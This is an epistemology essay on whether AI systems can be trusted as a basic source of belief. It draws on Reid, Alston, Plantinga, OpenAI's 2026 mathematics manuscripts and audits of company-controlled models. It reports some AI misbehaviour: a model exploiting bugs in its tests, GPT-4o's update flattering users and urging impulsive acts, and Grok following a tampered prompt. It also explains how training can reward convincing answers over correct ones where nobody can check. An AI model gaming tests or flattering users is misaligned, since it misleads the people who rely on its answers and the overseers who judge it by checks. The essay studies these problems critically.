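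This argument may seem to prove too much. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that only the examined ones are. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used a similar example in the 1950s to show that evidence from examined cases always fits some strange hypothesis about the others. People still expect unexamined emeralds to be green, because examining a stone does not affect its colour. Someone who thinks AI is a derived source could say that checking an answer does not affect its accuracy either.

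However, there is reason to expect AI systems to be less reliable on questions that people can't check. Developers improve their systems partly by rewarding answers that a person or a program has marked as correct. Where nobody can tell which answers are correct, developers can reward only answers that look correct. A system trained this way might learn to give correct answers to checkable questions but merely convincing answers to uncheckable ones. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in its tests is some evidence that a system can pass a check without doing the task well.

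Uncheckable questions may also be harder. Suppose a system gets each step of a problem right 99.9% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it never notices them. It will solve about 99% of problems that take 10 steps, 90% of those that take 100, and 37% of those that take 1,000. If people can check only the 10-step problems, they will see a 99% success rate, but they would be wrong to expect that rate on the 1,000-step problems, even though the system is equally reliable at every step.

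How well a system's record on checkable questions supports trust in its other answers depends on why people cannot check those answers. Suppose people have checked a program's word counts for 1,000 books and have no time to check the other ten million. The unchecked books are of the same kind as the checked ones, so the record is excellent evidence about them. A record of answering short chemistry questions would be weaker evidence that a system can predict what a drug will do over forty years. Lange's rule that users should reconsider deference outside the field in which people have validated a system covers the drug case, but it leaves open how different a question must be to count as outside.

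Galileo's critics had a similar doubt about his telescope. People could check what it showed of a distant tower by walking there, but they could not check what it showed of Jupiter this way. Optics later gave people a reason to trust telescopes about the sky by explaining why a lens should bend light from Jupiter the same way as light from a tower. People have no comparable theory of neural networks, since they generally cannot work out what procedure a trained network follows.

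### Answers that people settle later

Sometimes people can settle a question that nobody could check when the system answered it. The predicted event happens, for example, or a mathematician finds a proof short enough to read. Suppose that this happens with 20 of the system's answers, and 19 turn out to be right. If the system is reliable everywhere, the probability of this result is

20 × 0.99¹⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.165.

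If it is reliable only where checked, the probability is

20 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000019.

The result is about 8,700 times more probable if the system is reliable everywhere than if it is reliable only where checked, so the odds shift by that factor. Someone who began by thinking "reliable only where checked" was 100 times more likely should now think "reliable everywhere" is about 87 times more likely. The original 1,000 answers left the odds unchanged. These 20 change them greatly because they come from the part of the system's work that is in dispute.

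The calculation assumes that the 20 questions are typical of the uncheckable ones, and they may not be. People probably settle the easier questions first. Mathematicians and AI systems are both more likely to solve a problem that is short and precisely stated. A forecast for next year gets settled long before a forecast for the next forty years.

Suppose a tenth of the uncheckable questions are fairly easy, and the system gets 99% of those right but only 45% of the others, so its accuracy on all uncheckable questions is about 50%. If all 20 settled questions came from the easy tenth, the probability of 19 right answers is again 0.165. The result would then give no reason to think that the system is reliable everywhere rather than only on the questions that people eventually settle.

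The calculation also assumes the answers are independent. If the 20 answers followed from only four arguments, and people found all four sound, the odds would shift by a factor of about 15.

### Why perception does not face this problem

Alston's track-record argument for perception also moves from a sample to a general conclusion, but people can draw that sample from any conditions in which they use their senses. Someone who doubts her eyesight at dusk can walk up to the shape she took for a dog. Objects under water look closer than they are, and people can find this out by reaching for them. There is no large class of perceptual beliefs that people have to leave out of the sample because perception cannot check them.

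An AI's track record can include only its answers to checkable questions. People can establish that record with their own perception and reasoning, so it need not be circular, but it leaves out the uncheckable answers that the argument is supposed to support. The track record of perception is circular, though it has no comparable gap.

This difference lets a critic point to a fault in AI that perception does not share, which Reid's complaint about undue partiality seemed to rule out. A person who trusts her eyes does not have to assume that they work as well in some region she could never examine. But the difference also counts against the view that all trust in AI is earned through other sources, if that view is meant to allow trust in uncheckable answers. The further those answers are from anything people have checked, the less the earlier successes support them, and at some point people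 might have no reason of any kind to believe the system.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Machine learning researchers study part of this problem as easy-to-hard generalisation, a model's ability to do well on hard tasks after training on easy ones. In a typical design, researchers train one model only on easy questions with known answers, such as school exam questions, and another on hard questions, such as those for graduate students. They then test both on hard questions. If the two do about equally well, what the first model learned from easy questions has carried over to hard ones.

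This design directly addresses the worry about training because it imitates the situation of developers who can mark only some of a system's answers. If the model trained on easy questions gave convincing but wrong answers to the hard ones, the researchers would notice, but only because somebody knows the answers to the hard questions. A good result shows that a model can correctly answer harder questions than the ones its trainers marked. It supports trust in uncheckable answers only if the step from school questions to graduate questions resembles the step from graduate questions to ones that nobody can answer.

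Specialists can test models closer to the limit of human knowledge by setting questions whose answers they have kept private. First Proof does this with ten research-level problems in specialised areas of mathematics. OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the specialists solved them. It also acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A computer could not mark the model's work simply by comparing its final answer with a stored one, but experts can still check it.

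Mathematics has since provided a much larger, though uncontrolled, test. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition whose problems have known answers. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI expanded its evaluations to open problems after existing benchmarks became too easy to show further progress. The results that people have since confirmed show that the abilities behind the benchmark scores extend to at least some open problems. They don't show how much of this success came from training on easier problems.

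### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, most of them produced by a model it had not made public. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and that OpenAI acknowledged some of the others could contain errors.

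People do not have to trust the model about a result that Lean has checked, since they can rely on a proof checker that they understand. The checked results can support trust in the unchecked ones only if they include the model's failures as well as the proofs that Lean accepted. Lean accepts only correct proofs, so every accepted proof would be correct even if the model had been wrong most of the time.

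Suppose OpenAI had tried to put 200 main results into Lean and succeeded with 156, which would be 42% of 372 if each group has one main result. If the other 44 attempts had failed because the proofs were wrong, the model would have been right on 78% of the 200. If they had failed because putting a long argument into Lean takes a lot of work, the model might have been right every time. A reader who knows only that 42% of the results have a Lean version cannot tell these cases apart. It would be much more informative to know how many attempts exposed a mistake and how serious the mistakes were.

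OpenAI also released only the results it judged significant enough, after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model may have failed to solve some of the remaining problems. On others it may have produced proofs that somebody found to be wrong, and these cases matter most for estimating how often to believe it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

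Readers found mistakes quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. That one mistake undermined three papers is a small example of why it matters whether answers are independent. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

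These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure is not an estimate of the error rate, because some of the revisions may have been minor and mathematicians had not had time to read most of the papers. Sutherland expects that most of the results are right or fixable, but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean version. This seems reasonable, though he is himself extrapolating from the papers people have examined to those they have not.

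Some papers may be hard to examine. Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow a paper can't independently judge whether to believe the model that wrote it or a model that dismisses it. But people could still check such papers in principle, because they could put a correct proof into Lean even if no one could read the original.

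### What a formal proof leaves open

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from accepted axioms, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they care about. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and released a Lean proof with it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

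In this case the mismatch may be harmless, because a reader checking whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version and ignore the paper. A gap between the formal statement and the announced result would be worse. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. A committee of physicists withheld the 1,147-page proof while studying it, but later released the Lean code.

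The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that this code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes that form unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory, which, according to the post, OpenAI's model has not done. If the post is right, OpenAI's announcement could be misleading even if every line of the proof is correct.

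This criticism rests on comparing the result in the code with the official description of the problem, which is far easier than following a thousand pages of argument. Formal proof therefore makes it possible to check many results that people otherwise couldn't, and leaves them a smaller task that they can do themselves. This supports the view that AI is a derived source in mathematics, but it also limits what success in mathematics can show about other subjects. Developers can use proof checkers to grade a model's work during training, even when no person could. They have no such tool for the forty-year effects of a drug, so a model could become extremely reliable about theorems and remain unreliable about medicine.

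### Mistakes in the answer key

The worked example relied on people having correctly marked the 1,000 checkable answers. That assumption can be too optimistic. For example, experts wrote the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, so that a computer could mark the answers. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, later had to correct errors in it.

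Errors in an answer key can make a system look less or more accurate than it is. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a system that is always right will score only 95%. A system that scores 99% must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 4% of the questions, which would strongly suggest that it had seen the key in training. Either way, people who take the score at face value will misjudge the system even before they extrapolate to uncheckable questions.

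It also matters whether AI helps to find errors in the answer key. If a model's answer differs from the key and a mathematician then reworks the problem, the correction rests on her reasoning, and the model's answer only showed which problem to recheck. If nobody can rework the problem and the benchmark's maintainers accept the model's answer, the key now includes AI output. Arguing from the model's score on those questions to its reliability would be circular in Alston's sense.

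Even when people confirm every correction to the answer key, re-examining only the disagreements can inflate a model's score. Suppose that a model disagrees with the key on 10 problems out of 100, and people re-examine only those 10. They find that the model was right on 6 of them, so its score rises from 90 to 96. But nobody has re-examined the other 90 problems, and the model and the key may have given the same wrong answer to some of them. To avoid this bias, people would also have to re-examine a random sample of those 90.

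### A theorem about accuracy and trust

The problem so far has been whether people have enough evidence to trust a system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, ask instead what follows if people do trust it. They prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The result depends on strict definitions of these words:

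- **AI system:** something that takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by answering "don't know".
- **Accurate:** the system never makes a false claim, so on every instance it either answers correctly or abstains. If its behaviour is partly random, any answer that it has some chance of giving must be correct.
- **Trusted:** a group of people trust the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption can rest on proof, testing or both, and it can be mistaken.
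- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance of the task, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The proof adapts the methods Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used in the 1930s to show that there are limits to what formal systems can prove and what computers can decide. In its simplest version, an AI system is used to determine whether computer programs always finish running. The system itself always finishes and uses no randomness. The argument uses a program that asks the system whether that very program always finishes. If the system answers yes, the program runs for ever. If the system gives any other answer, the program stops at once.

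Suppose a system is asked whether a program will stop, and the program is written to run forever if the system answers yes and to stop otherwise. A yes would be wrong, so an accurate system does not answer yes, and the program stops. A no would therefore also be wrong, so the system has to abstain. But anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops, and so can solve a problem that the system cannot.

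Retraining the system to recognise this program does not help, because someone can write a new program that consults the retrained system. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding paths through networks, and recognising harmful programs. For some network problems, an accurate and trusted system would need almost as many steps as there are points in the network, although a person can give a short proof of the answer.

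This definition of accuracy is much stricter than Alston's reliability, which requires only that a source yield mostly true beliefs. One false theorem is enough to show that a system is not accurate. So Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that attach probabilities to their answers, where the probabilities need to be right only to within 0.25. Even then, for any such system that always finishes running, there is a program that can be proved to stop with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains when asked about it.

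Panigrahy and Sharan point out that their theorem concerns the worst case, and that a system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem therefore does not show that people could never come to depend entirely on AI, even if there would always be a question that they could settle and it could not. The problems in the proofs refer to the system itself, which few questions in medicine or physics do. Panigrahy and Sharan also say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior. A person is in much the same position as the system if someone asks her whether she will answer "no" to this question. She cannot correctly say yes or no, though an onlooker might know the answer.

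The theorem is more closely connected with extrapolation. The person's proof that the program finishes uses the premise that the system is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan count her as having a proof because her trust supplies that premise, and they do not ask where the trust came from. If she trusts the system because of its record on checkable questions, her proof is only as good as the inference from those questions to this one. The system might be wrong about this sort of program, and the program might run forever. The theorem therefore cannot replace evidence of accuracy or help decide whether a good record extends to questions that nobody has checked.

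### What would settle the matter

People could get better evidence by choosing questions before anyone knows which of them will be settled. They could draw a random sample of questions that nobody can check at present, record the system's answers, and then try hard to settle every question. They would also have to report the ones they failed to settle. Suppose they sample 25 questions, settle 20, and find that 19 of the answers are right. The system was then right about at least 76% of the sample, even if its other five answers were all wrong. If they sample 200 and still settle only 20, the system's accuracy on the sample could be anything from 9.5% to 99.5%, so the same 19 correct answers would establish very little without some assumption about the remaining 180.

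A second kind of evidence would come from answers that become checkable later. When people develop a new way of checking, such as formalizing proofs in Lean, they can apply it to answers the system gave before the method existed. If those answers were consistently as accurate as the ones people could already check, it would be harder to believe that the system was reliable only where checked. If accuracy fell as questions got further from the ones people could already check, they could estimate how quickly it fell, and they would have a reason to trust the system on questions slightly beyond what they can check, but not far beyond. The test should use answers from before the method existed because developers would soon train new systems with it.

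Understanding how a system reaches its answers would help where neither of these methods could. If researchers found that a model used the same procedure for short and long problems, they would have some reason to trust its answers to the long ones, much as optics gave people a reason to trust what a telescope showed of Jupiter. They would still need to check that the procedure worked on long problems, since small errors could accumulate.

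None of this would apply to questions that people never settle, and some questions take too long to settle for the result to be useful. If a system predicts that a drug will be safe for forty years, people can confirm the prediction only after forty years. By then they will probably be using a different system, and they will need a reason to think that the old system's record applies to the new one.

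## Whether a source that companies design and control can be basic

Companies decide how their AI systems should behave, and they can alter or replace a system while people are relying on it. No one designed human eyes or can replace everyone's overnight. A critic might therefore say that no source with an owner can be basic, however reliable it has been.

Alston's definition does not mention makers or owners, so it gives the critic little help. But contrary evidence can remove a person's entitlement to rely on a source, and facts about who made the source and who can change it may be such evidence.

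### Reid's argument from a common maker

Reid thought the origin of a source of belief mattered. In a passage from 1764, which *The Philosophy of Reid* reprints, he imagines a sceptic who tells him to give up every belief that does not rest on reason, including his belief in the objects he sees. Reid asks why he should trust reason more than perception, since both came "out of the same shop" and the same artist made them. If the artist gave him one faulty product, the other may be faulty too.

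*Revisiting Reid on Religion* (Buras 2021) explains the reasoning behind this reply. People have to trust some of their faculties, because otherwise they would have no justified beliefs to argue from. Every faculty sometimes errs, so Reid sees no rational basis for trusting only some of them and concludes that people should trust them all. By this he means that the faculties generally lead to the truth, though any of them can go wrong on a particular occasion.

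*Shopping for apples and appendixes* (2007), a blog post about Reid, objects that one shop can make products of very different quality. Its author admires Apple's iPod but jokes that the company should stop making its desktop operating system. But a customer can judge each product without relying on either, while the sceptic has no comparable way to find out that reason is better than perception. Reid's argument works best against someone who prefers one source to another and cannot explain why.

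Taken literally, the argument that it is arbitrary to trust one faculty over another from the same maker does not support trusting AI, because AI has a different maker. Someone who trusts her eyes and not a chatbot can point out that a company made the chatbot. That answers this charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is a worse source of belief than her eyes.

A defender could reply that AI comes indirectly from the same source as human perception, memory and reasoning. Developers train language models on text that people wrote using these faculties, and they rely on the same faculties to design the training. Anyone who distrusts AI because of what went into it would then seem to distrust human beings.

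This reply wrongly implies that horoscopes deserve as much trust as chemistry textbooks, since people used the same faculties to write both. Even if the text were reliable, training turns it into numerical weights by a process that is not itself human reasoning, and that process could introduce errors that were not in the text.

Reid's comments on language suggest a more modest version of the reply. He thinks people at first trust both their senses and one another by instinct. Later, experience of deceit weakens their trust in what people say, while the constancy of the laws of nature confirms their trust in the senses. If AI inherits its standing from human records, it should have the same standing as human testimony, including the same reasons for caution. That would fit the suggestion that AI belongs to an old source of belief and is not a new basic one.

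Reid also cared about the maker's character. He says that he deals with God as he dealt with his parents and tutors, whom he believed before he knew what a lie was and later found to be honest. Buras explains that for Reid such reflection raises instinctive knowledge to a higher, reflective kind. The maker's character can therefore be a reason for trust or for doubt, and the doubt could spread. Reid believed that a faculty of taste leads people from the beauty of nature to the excellence of the mind behind it. Buras points out that if there were no God, this faculty would be unreliable, and on Reid's reasoning one faulty product is a reason to worry about everything else from the same shop.

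By the same reasoning, if one of a company's AI models turns out to be unreliable because of how the company trained it, people have a reason to doubt other models that the company trained in the same way. Reid held that people's natural beliefs could be generally wrong only if there were a cause of error as general as the error itself. It is hard to name such a cause for human faculties without supposing a deceiving demon, but for AI systems an obvious candidate is what the company rewards them for during training.

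### Design that aims at truth

Plantinga makes the purpose of a faculty part of what people need for knowledge. He uses the word "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. A faculty's design plan is a specification of how it is supposed to work. *Intelligent Design and Selective History* quotes his account, on which a belief has warrant if it meets four conditions:

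1. The faculties that produce the belief are functioning properly.
2. The person is in an environment similar enough to the one that her faculties' design suits.
3. The part of the design plan that governs the belief has the production of true beliefs as its purpose.
4. The design plan is a good one, which means that beliefs formed according to it are likely to be true.

Plantinga's account does not support objecting to AI simply because someone designed it. He explains proper function with artifacts such as radios and aeroplanes, whose makers had a purpose. According to Gifford Archives, he argues that a naturalistic theory of knowledge needs a supernatural account of the world to support it, because human faculties need a design plan too.

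The third condition is more demanding. Books At Glance's *Warrant and Proper Function, by Alvin Plantinga* stresses that the faculties must aim at truth and not at something else, such as survival or pleasure. Suppose a seriously ill woman believes she will recover, and she believes this because human minds are built to produce hope that helps people survive. Her mind is working properly, and she may even be right, but her belief has no warrant because the part of her mind that produced it was not aiming at truth.

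The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes cases that Kenneth Boyce and Plantinga use to explain why the aim matters even if the belief is true. In each case, a person meets various other conditions that philosophers have proposed for knowledge, but her belief is true only by accident. Boyce and Plantinga think this is partly because she did not arrive at the truth in the way the design plan specifies. The hopeful patient who recovers is right by accident in roughly this sense.

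Plantinga wrote about the believer's own faculties, and AI systems mostly aren't among them. But it seems reasonable to ask the same questions about an AI system's design, whether the system counts as a faculty, as Truetemp's thermometer perhaps could, or as something a person consults. The second condition, that a faculty operate in the environment it was designed for, then resembles the problem of extrapolation, since a question that nobody can check may lie outside the environment that the system's training prepared it for. The third condition, that the design aim at true belief, raises the question of what the company was trying to make the system do.

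### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training behind the update. The company first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals concern whether responses are correct, helpful or safe, and one concerns whether users like them.

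The update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes its responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

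Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model pursues human approval, and may do so by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate it instead of giving better answers. This closely resembles the cases that Plantinga's third condition excludes, in which beliefs are formed with an aim other than truth, except that the aim here is approval instead of survival or pleasure.

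OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The automated test results were good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

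Whether this failure was a malfunction depends on what determines a system's design plan. If the company's stated intentions determine it, the updated model malfunctioned, because OpenAI's published guidelines discourage sycophancy. If the reward signals determine it, the model worked as designed, but it was designed partly to win approval. Either way, the beliefs that people formed from its flattering answers lack warrant. But the difference matters for judging the next system, because a company can repair a malfunction without changing its aims. Relying only on OpenAI's intentions would be generous to the company, since the model learned from the reward signals and not from the guidelines alone.

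Flattery matters most where people cannot check the answers. Suppose that training gives an answer one point if a checker marks it correct and a tenth of a point if the user likes it. When there is a known answer, a true but unwelcome response earns 1 and a false but welcome one earns 0.1, so training favours the truth. When nobody can check, the true response earns nothing and the false one still earns 0.1. User approval then decides which response training favours, however little weight it has. The honesty a model learned on checkable questions could carry over to the others, since it might not learn separate habits for the two kinds. But training would still reward pleasing falsehoods over unwelcome truths in the domain where AI has the best claim to be basic.

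It also helped that people could recognise the April failure. A reader can often tell that something is wrong with a reply urging her to act on impulse, but she would find it harder to tell that a system had skewed a forty-year drug forecast towards the answer she hoped for.

The case shows that a company can unintentionally change what a model aims at, and that its own tests may miss the change. It does not show that current systems flatter their users, since it involved only one update, in early 2025, and OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. But the general difficulty remained after GPT-4o, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests showed more than a year later.

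### Evolution did not aim at truth either

Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, whether or not their beliefs are true. If a source has to aim at truth, human perception may fail the same test. Plantinga avoids this result because he thinks God designed human faculties, and he regards the result as a serious problem for people who believe in evolution without God. He allows that undirected evolution might have given people their design plans, but he treats conscious design as the central case.

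Many philosophers would reject that restriction. *Intelligent Design and Selective History* considers selection history as another source of purpose. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive, and nobody had to intend it. Eyesight could likewise have the function of producing true beliefs if it helped animals survive by informing them correctly. *Reliabilism, proper function, and serendipitous malfunction* (2007) criticises Plantinga for assuming creationism in his understanding of design and function.

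Selection does not always favour true beliefs. Suppose that when an animal hears a rustle in the grass, there is a 5% chance that a predator made it. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and an animal that is caught loses 100. Staying put loses 5 units on average, so an animal that always believes there is a predator and runs does better than one that never believes this, although its belief is false 95% of the time. Perhaps it only believes that there might be a predator, which is true. A commentary from the Rotman Institute mentions people's systematic cognitive failures as a puzzle for the alternative view that God made human faculties in his own image.

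Training resembles natural selection, since it keeps whatever tendencies earned high scores. But in natural selection, false beliefs about many everyday matters tend to be dangerous, because an animal can fall off a cliff whatever anyone thinks about the cliff. When training relies on users' approval, a false response may score well because it pleases the user. Approval is therefore linked to truth only as far as the user can recognise it.

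Some AI training is more like the cliff. A program either runs or fails, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, whatever anyone hopes. Models that learn from results like these are under pressure to be right. The comparison with evolution therefore supports trust in AI much more on some subjects than on others, and least where training relies on human opinion of answers that nobody can check.

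Philosophers who care only about reliability can treat a source's aim as evidence of whether it is reliable. On their view, a source designed to win approval could still justify beliefs if it happened to be reliable, but people who know its aim have less reason to expect that it is. Alston's definition creates a further difficulty for those who think AI could be basic. People can learn about a company's aims from documents, interviews and former employees, without relying on its AI. If they learn that the company trained its system carefully for truth, they can begin to argue independently that it is reliable, which could make it a derived source, and if they learn that the company trained it to please, they have a reason to distrust it. AI could be basic only if people could not learn enough about how it was made to settle whether it is reliable. Perception avoids this difficulty because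 people learned about its origins by using perception.

### Altering a source while people rely on it

An AI company can also change a system after people have come to trust it. The AI company xAI gives its chatbot Grok a prompt, written instructions that shape its replies on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then kept bringing up claims about violence against white people in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the change was unauthorised and violated the company's policies.

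xAI had a process for reviewing changes to the prompt, but whoever made this one got round it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. It wasn't the first time. Grok had briefly censored certain sources in February, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change for that too.

People quickly noticed the change in May because Grok's replies were so strange. Omissions are harder to notice, since a reply that leaves out a source can read perfectly well. An example from Coeckelbergh's *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025), which discusses how AI affects people's control over their beliefs, helps to explain why this matters. Claire grew up in a racist environment and later learns that there is no scientific evidence for her racist beliefs. Someone might deliberately use AI to target her with propaganda, or she might end up, perhaps by accident,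 in an online bubble that leaves out other voices. She remains free to change her mind, but doing so becomes harder.

Claire's situation shows a weakness in the idea that people may trust a source until they meet contrary evidence. That rule is sensible only if such evidence has a fair chance of reaching them. If one company controls both the source's answers and most of what people read about those answers, not having met contrary evidence gives them very little reason to trust the source.

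Companies also withdraw systems. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5.5's retirement from ChatGPT for October 2026, and users lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days after its launch in June 2026. Losing access doesn't cast doubt on answers people have already received, just as a person who goes blind doesn't have to give up what she learned by sight. But someone who has learned when a particular model tends to be wrong may have to learn this again for its replacement.

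Changing a model without changing its name is worse in this respect, because people may not realise that they need to start again. Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It expected the April update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it, and it later acknowledged that it had said too little in its release notes. A user who had tested GPT-4o carefully before that update had a good record of the earlier version, but she was using a different one over the last weekend of April.

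### What control rules out

It seems too strong to require that nobody else decide what a basic source says. Other people can lie, and governments can censor books, yet Reid counted testimony as a basic source. A source that someone controls can also be basic in Alston's sense, meaning that people cannot show it is reliable without relying on it. Suppose that a surgeon could edit everyone's memories while they slept. People would be no better able than before to show that memory is reliable without relying on memory, and they might be less able, because he could edit their memories of the tests. Memory would still be basic, but people who knew about the surgeon would have a good reason not to trust it.

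Control therefore threatens the right to rely on a source more than it threatens basic status as Alston defines it. But the mere possibility of interference does not remove that right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, Reid answered Descartes's demon by showing that the demon hypothesis is no more likely than the common-sense belief that the world is much as people perceive it to be. Nobody has ever found such a demon, but people have caught companies changing their systems for the worse, so a user's worry about this is not far-fetched.

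How much doubt is reasonable depends partly on how long a bad change lasts. Suppose a company makes one harmful change a year and users notice it within four days. Someone who consults the system on a random day has about a 1% chance of meeting the altered version, which is too small to matter for most purposes. In a domain where nobody can check the answers, the same change might last six months, and her chance would be about 50%, which is a serious reason for doubt.

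Whether such a source can be basic also depends on what its controller could gain by interfering. An owner with strong political views has little reason to interfere with answers about algebra, and more reason to interfere with those about an election or the safety of the company's products. A user could reasonably trust a system by default on some subjects and ask for evidence on others, as people do with human speakers.

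Asking the system whether anyone has tampered with it would not help, because whoever changed its other answers could have changed that one too. If people have no other source in a domain, the doubt will remain until they get evidence about the controller. So AI can still be impossible to vindicate in such a domain when a company controls it, but that control can leave people without a right to believe its answers there. It would then be the wrong kind of basic source, more like the crystal ball than like perception.

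Evidence about the controller could remove the doubt without turning AI into a derived source. Evidence that nobody has tampered with a system doesn't show that it is reliable, since an untouched system may still be unreliable. Someone who learns that the surgeon has never edited her memories can go back to trusting them, but she still has no independent proof that her memory is reliable. A defender of AI as a basic source can therefore welcome inspection, as long as it only restores trust that people were already entitled to.

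### Open weights, audits and competing owners

If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy and run it. The company can then no longer withdraw or secretly change that copy. Users can confirm that their copy matches the original by comparing short codes that a standard program calculates from the two files. But open weights do not show what the company rewarded during training, and since people generally can't work out from the weights what procedure a network follows, a bias that was there at the start will remain. Most users would also still use a version that a company runs for them.

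Publishing the prompt solves even less, because outsiders must still trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and the prompt is only one of the things that shape a system's answers. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the incident in May 2025 so that the public could comment on every change. This did not prevent a later episode in which the company had to undo its own prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025).

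Audits could cover the training as well. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that people should trust AI systems as sources of knowledge only if the systems are demonstrably competent, open to refutation and intellectually virtuous in their behaviour. They also want technical records of where information came from. The researchers work at Google, which makes such systems, but outsiders could verify the properties they propose. One risk they discuss is that human review of AI's work becomes obsolete, which would make the first two requirements hard to apply.

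An audit can also miss problems that its tests don't cover. An auditor who had repeated OpenAI's own checks in April 2025 would have found good scores and satisfied users. To find the sycophancy, she would have had to test for it specifically or take the expert testers' vague unease more seriously than the company did.

Several competing owners would make it harder for any one of them to mislead people. When Grok started talking about South Africa, its users could compare it with other chatbots and notice that it differed from the rest, without having to believe any of them. However, competition does not protect people from faults the owners share, and it may encourage one such fault, flattery. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o seemed to like it. If companies compete for users who enjoy flattery, each has a reason to supply it, and comparing their systems will not expose it.

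People could test whether these remedies work. An independent group could detect alterations by asking the system the same private set of questions every day. If a change affected 2% of answers at random, a set of 500 questions would miss it only about once in 24,000 times. Real changes are not random, though, and a set with no questions about South Africa could have missed the change to Grok.

A harder test would have a company plant biases in copies of a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it planted can find them. If auditors with access to the weights and training records found nearly all the biases, including ones that affected only uncheckable answers, people would have good reason to think that audits can answer the doubt about control. If they found only the crude ones, the doubt would remain for uncheckable answers, which matter most here.

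People can test a system for sycophancy without knowing the right answers. Suppose testers ask it 100 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a user who hopes for a yes and once as a user who hopes for a no. If the system tells both users what they want to hear on 30 of the questions, then at least 30 of its 200 answers must be false, whatever the truth is. The test would work even with questions that nobody can settle, and the testers would not have to believe anything the system told them.

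A system that gave both users the same answer could still favour its owner. To detect this, testers could compare models from owners whose interests conflict, or check whether a model's answers on contested subjects shifted after the company changed hands. If they found no such shifts over many years and many owners, a company's control over its AI would give us about as much reason for doubt as people's ability to lie does.

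## Whether people will keep an alternative to relying on AI

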